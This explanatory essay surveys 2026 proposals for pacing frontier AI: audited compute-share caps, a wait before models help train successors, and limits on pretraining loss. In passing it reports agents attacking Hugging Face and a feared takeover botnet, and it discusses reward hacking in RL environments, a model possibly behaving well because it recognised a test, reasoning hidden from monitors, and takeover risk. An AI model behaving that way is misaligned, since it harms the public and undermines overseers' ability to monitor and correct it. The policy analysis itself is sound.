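In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) grants that limits on inputs such as compute are easy to measure and agree to, but says they "seem fairly easy to game". He expects politicians to take much blunter measures if nobody has worked out a sophisticated way to pace AI, such as shutting down a lab or ordering companies to use all their compute for customers. An imperfect percentage cap may be better than those measures.

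### Auditing the shares

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic bookkeeping is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because the cap would give companies strong reasons to cheat. With additional auditing, they think they could hold the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure.

If the 6% is a share of a company's total compute, a company that reports using 15% for research could be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows. With compute tripling each year, the extra compute would shorten the lag by almost four months. If the 6% is a share of the reported figure, the true figure would be at most 15.9%, and the lag would shrink by less than three weeks.

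The random sample of projects would catch large deceptions better than small ones. If 10% of the compute labelled as non-capabilities R&D were really capabilities work, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time. At 2%, the chance would be 45% in any one report, but about 97% over six reports. The auditor would still have to recognise that the project was mislabelled.

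Links between jobs in the log should help an auditor who doubts that a project is safety research, by showing which agents it started and what they did. Lifland and colleagues suggest placing auditors inside companies and letting AI systems help them read the records. A company could then erase the AI's memory so that it doesn't carry away trade secrets. They also suggest devices that monitor network traffic between chips, and cryptographic proofs about what software is running. They think government-backed auditors would be enough for domestic rules, but a deal with China would need hardware that can withstand tampering by a state.

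Making the chief executive and the board legally liable for the published compute shares would strengthen the audit. Dean and Larsen expect that executives and directors would then want their own staff to check the figures carefully, though executives could still lie and employees could hide work from them.

Auditing would be useful even without a cap. Lifland argues that almost any restriction on AI research needs a verified account of compute, because otherwise a company can break the restriction on unmonitored chips. A company that chose to slow down could also use the audit to prove to its competitors that it had done so.

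### One percentage for every company

If every company initially uses the same share of its compute for capabilities research, a common cap on that share leaves their relative positions unchanged. For example, if a company with 100 units of compute and a rival with 50 both use 64% for research, a 15% cap would reduce their research compute from 64 and 32 units to 15 and 7.5. The larger company would still have twice as much, and in the ratio form of the contest models its odds of winning would stay the same.

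In practice, companies divide their compute differently. Suppose one has many customers and the other has few:

| | Total compute | Research before the cap | Research at 15% | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many customers | 100 | 40 | 15 | 2.7-fold |
| Few customers | 50 | 40 | 7.5 | 5.3-fold |

The two companies began with equal research compute, but the cap gives the one with more customers a lead of 2 to 1. The other must move 32.5 units out of research and may not have enough buyers for them. If it gives up its surplus chips, its total compute falls, and so does its research allowance. It could rent them to someone else, but whether that helps depends on how the rules count rented-out chips.

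If each company could instead use a fixed 15 units of compute for research, the two would stay equal, but the larger company would lose the benefit of any new chips it bought. Large companies would therefore probably prefer a percentage cap, and small ones a fixed cap.

A company can also find it easier to give up research if it wasn't leading in it. According to Leicht, Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might shift more of its compute from R&D to running models for users. Leicht adds that cynics might attribute this to Meta being better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs.

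### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on keeping superintelligent AI under human control, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Although stated as a percentage, the pledge was a fixed amount, because it referred to the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If OpenAI's compute tripled each year, the pledge would equal about 0.7% of the company's total compute by mid-2026.

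The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. *Fortune* reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

Outsiders learned of the shortfall from departing staff and the press, because OpenAI had not published accounts that would have let them check the pledge. The regular audited disclosures that Dean and Larsen propose would have revealed it within weeks. But even if OpenAI had kept its promise, its capabilities research might not have slowed. A minimum for safety restrains capabilities research only if the compute comes from that research, and OpenAI could have taken the 20% from compute used to serve customers or from newly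 bought chips.

### The options of August 2026

Three months before Dean and Larsen's proposal, Lifland and colleagues set out four ways for the US government to slow domestic AI development. The simplest was a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers.

After the pause, companies would have to devote at least perhaps 70% of their compute to customers and 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities R&D. In the model, the safety research is assumed to advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, making the effective share 10%. If companies started at 64%, their research compute would fall by a factor of 6.4. With compute tripling annually, that would create a lag of about 1.7 years.

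To stop companies from disguising capabilities research as safety work, Lifland and colleagues would make them publish the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that cheated would then be sharing its capabilities research with its rivals. The auditor would mainly have to check that the company had published the work, which is easier than judging what the work was for. But companies might keep their best models and algorithms out of safety experiments to avoid leaking them, which would make the research less useful.

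Lifland and colleagues would therefore start by requiring companies to spend at least about 5% of their compute on safety, and raise that minimum once the rules worked. A minimum this low would do little harm even if companies spent all of the safety compute on capabilities. The government would also measure the capabilities of companies' internal models and adjust the minimums. If the government kept raising the minimums as AI improved, the capabilities share would fall, and more of the delay would come late, when Lifland and colleagues think it is most valuable.

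An alternative to the minimums is a waiting period before companies can use their newest models for AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) think a compute cap is about as good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two to get both an immediate and a lasting slowdown.

The most ambitious option in the August post was a ceiling on risk. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the government might require each company to keep that chance below 1% a month. Three companies that each ran a 1% monthly risk for 17 months would together have a 40% chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover. Lifland and colleagues chose the 1% limit because they thought a full-speed race might carry a 75% risk, and that 40% might be achievable without letting China take the lead.

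Unlike a compute cap, a risk ceiling would reward companies for using safer methods. Lifland and colleagues called a risk ceiling their best guess at the ideal system, but they worried that companies would pressure the assessors and that a hostile government could use subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked. A percentage cap is harder to abuse because it is the same for every company. In December, Lifland still preferred compute caps to Amodei's proposal to block models whose safety measures have not kept up with their capabilities (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026).

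IFP, a think tank, proposes that policymakers identify the kinds of automated AI research most likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. Only companies that exceeded a threshold would get government incentives to move compute and other resources into serving users, building applications or making AI research safer. This would avoid slowing research that is still harmless, but the government would have to notice in time when a company had done so.

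A cap that applied only to American companies could also let China catch up. In August, Lifland and colleagues put the American lead in capability at about four to eight months. They estimated that China would need longer, about a year, to close it if American development stopped, because Chinese companies rely heavily on American models and algorithms. They concluded that domestic measures alone could gain at most a year or so, which is about the delay that Dean and Larsen expect from a 15% cap.

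## Limits tied to a developer's previous model

A developer can also control its pace by limiting how far each model goes beyond the previous one, or how soon the next may follow. Anthropic and OpenAI included comparisons with earlier models in their first safety policies in 2023, but only to decide when to run tests. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed using such a comparison to slow AI research.

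### Fourfold and twofold triggers

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required new tests for dangerous capabilities each time effective compute rose fourfold, even during a training run. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a developer doubles the FLOP in a run, and new algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result, effective compute rises fourfold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough.

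Anthropic also wanted a safety buffer, so it intended its tests to give a warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided the warning could have at most four times as much effective compute at the next test, which would leave it at least a factor of 1.5 below that level.

Both triggers were thresholds, so a developer whose model passed the tests could take the next step immediately. Both companies later moved away from fixed multiples. Anthropic now publishes periodic risk reports, and its thresholds describe what models can do, including how much they speed up AI research. OpenAI's 2025 revision applies to any new or updated model that could plausibly reach one of its capability thresholds. By November 2026, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI also required a review when a model moved from research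 to staff use and again when it moved to release.

### A wait before a model helps build the next

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei's first essay on the subject, appeared in September and gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to make their systems safer.

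The November essay outlines a law with five principles, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. In the passage Lifland quotes, Amodei says companies have used AI for years on mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor with no human involvement or understanding. To draw a line between the two, Amodei would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

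A law would have to define "significantly more capable". Suppose the wait applied only to a model with at least twice the effective compute of the company's previous one. A company that increased its model's effective compute 1.5-fold every month would never have to wait, even though the total increase after a year would be 130-fold. Lawmakers could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed a wait.

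Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" and that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work.

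### How much time the delays gain

The AI Futures Project estimated the effects with its forecasting model of AI research. These are the median delays that Lifland reports:

| Rule | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

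The estimate assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Both of its medians are very uncertain.

By the same method, Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small largely because the simulation delays the pretraining run but lets research continue. If effective compute grows 30-fold a year, as in the earlier example of moving thresholds, it rises about 1.5-fold in six weeks. A run that starts six weeks late can therefore use about 1.5 times as much effective compute, and the resulting model is close to where the company would have been anyway. The company mainly loses six weeks of help from the new model.

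In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are longer than the waits because each new generation of models has to wait. They are still short because researchers can keep working with the best model already cleared for use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

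None of these figures comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. But they all depend on one forecasting model, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

### A common limit on loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, would instead have developers stop at an agreed level of pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, so developers should compare how well their models predict it.

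The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the published figure is an average over many tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's own code, but doesn't know what they will be. One milestone for crossing a limit might be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

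OpenAI may be close to that range. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached a loss of 0.732 by November. From there, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four months at the newer rate, compared with about 17 and 28 months at the older rate.

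Loss figures from different companies are hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.625. A rule against losses below 0.70 would stop only the second model. Dividing the total by the number of characters would remove this problem. Developers would also need to use the same test text, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could provide fairly easily.

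### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December with his company's figures. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported them in detail in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, then stayed there for two more models. It had dropped to 0.250 by April 2026 and to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest released model. An internal model from November reached 0.225. These figures are not on the same scale as OpenAI's.

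Kaplan agrees that loss is useful for research and forecasting. It sums up broad ability in one number and doesn't hit a ceiling as ordinary benchmarks do. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, which may add its own dangers. Kaplan thinks loss reflects capability far better than training compute does, because algorithms have improved so much. Even a company that didn't limit its pace of research might stay at the frontier without a training run above 10^26 FLOP.

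However, the gains from reinforcement learning, which a loss limit leaves out, can be large. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had the same loss, 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

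Kaplan also warns that a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the finished model, either by changing how it ends pretraining or by training partly for some goal other than predicting the next token. The developer would lose almost nothing by doing this, because customers don't pay for a low loss. To get a lower score on capability tests, by contrast, it would have to sell a worse product or lie. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite loss on any text containing a Z, but could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to catch tricks that crude, but think it may be unclear whether some unusual training methods count as cheating.

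Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores. As evidence, he compares four recent Claude models that went through similar later training. Their scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, with the weakest base model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, with the strongest.

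Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. It covers only four models, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognised the test. OpenAI worries that stronger base models can do more reasoning without writing it down where a monitor could read it. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitors to improve along with the models. Anthropic has a stake in the question because a strict loss limit could block the run it plans for January.

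Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures. Companies would track capability after all training, whether a model can evade monitoring, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how involved humans remain. Independent evaluators inside the companies would test unreleased models during a waiting period. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) similarly writes that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as model performance.

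This would cover more of the danger, but it would be harder to turn into a limit. Companies would have to agree on how to weigh the measures, and a developer would learn some of the results only after training the model. Larsen and colleagues therefore still favour a loss limit, even if it is incomplete, because companies could improve the standard. They warn that today's base models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also want limits on algorithmic research, to keep unused improvements from accumulating during the halt.

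### Fourfold steps add up

A limit on steps is relative to the developer's previous model, so each completed step raises the level that the next one may reach. A loss limit, by contrast, is absolute. A limit of 0.70 on an agreed test is the same for every developer and does not change when someone builds a better model.

Suppose a developer may increase effective compute at most fourfold with each model, and must wait 90 days after each one before building the next:

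| Day | Effective compute, compared with the starting model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 90 | 4 |
| 180 | 16 |
| 270 | 64 |
| 360 | 256 |

The developer obeys the rule all year and ends with 256 times the effective compute it began with, which is eight doublings. Growth of 30-fold a year is only about five doublings, so the rule would not slow a company growing at that rate unless its progress became about 1.6 times as fast. Limiting a company to 30-fold growth a year would require a wait of about 150 days.

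The table leaves out training time. If each run took 45 days and could start only after the wait, the cycle would last 135 days and the yearly increase would be about 42-fold. Amodei's proposal is looser than this example because it does not cap the size of a step or stop a company from starting the next run with help from older models.

A rule like this can still prevent the outcome Amodei fears most, a loop in which each model quickly builds a much better one. With a 90-day wait, developers could start using a newly trained model to build the next one at most about four times a year, and people would have time to examine each model first. But the rule sets no final limit, so if some level of capability is too dangerous to reach at all, the developer will still reach it after enough permitted steps.

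### A developer that starts behind

Suppose the leader's model has 64 units of effective compute and a laggard's has 4, and the fourfold rule applies to both. If each takes the largest step allowed, the leader stays 16 times ahead. After two steps, or 180 days, the laggard reaches 64 units and the leader reaches 1,024. Under an absolute limit of 64 units, the leader would have to stop and the laggard would catch up.

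The step limit is hardest on a trailing developer that could otherwise catch up in one jump, for example by copying published methods. That developer would have to spend 180 days reaching a model no better than one its rival already uses, and could reasonably argue that the wait protects the leader's business more than the public. A new company has no previous model, so the rule would have to set a starting level for it.

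Regulators could exempt any model behind the frontier. The laggard could then go from 4 units to 64 in one step, but its staff would have no experience of controlling models in between. The danger depends partly on whether the leader shares what it has learned. The exemption would also tie the laggard's limit to a rival's model, so every advance by the leader would raise the level everyone else could jump to.

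If the wait of 60 to 90 days applied only to American companies, the resulting delay of 3.5 to 5 months could use up much of their lead over China, which is about four to eight months. But China would probably slow down too, because its companies rely on American models and, as Lifland and colleagues point out, would have worse models and algorithms to steal.

### Steps that bind only one company

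Anthropic's wait and its training delay don't restrain anyone else. A rival that keeps going gains whatever time Anthropic gives up, and Anthropic can drop either measure at any time. Amodei's answer is what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a careful practice is workable, and competition for staff and customers then leads others to copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

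In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes this mechanism but doubts that the safety gains justify speeding up the field. By Amodei's own admission, it works best for the leading company, and being ahead also speeds up everyone else. Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals both to be safer and to go faster, and Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's own standard of safety "woefully inadequate".

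Companies have copied each other on some things in 2026. Anthropic promised in September to give independent evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI has since made the same commitment. OpenAI published its loss figures on 22 November, and Anthropic followed within two weeks. But granting access and publishing data are much smaller sacrifices than leaving a finished model unused, so these examples only weakly support the idea that rivals will copy a delay.

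Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as first steps towards the law he proposes, rather than relying on imitation alone. He wrote in September that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. Lifland thinks the 14-day wait is useful practice for a longer one, but expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary too.
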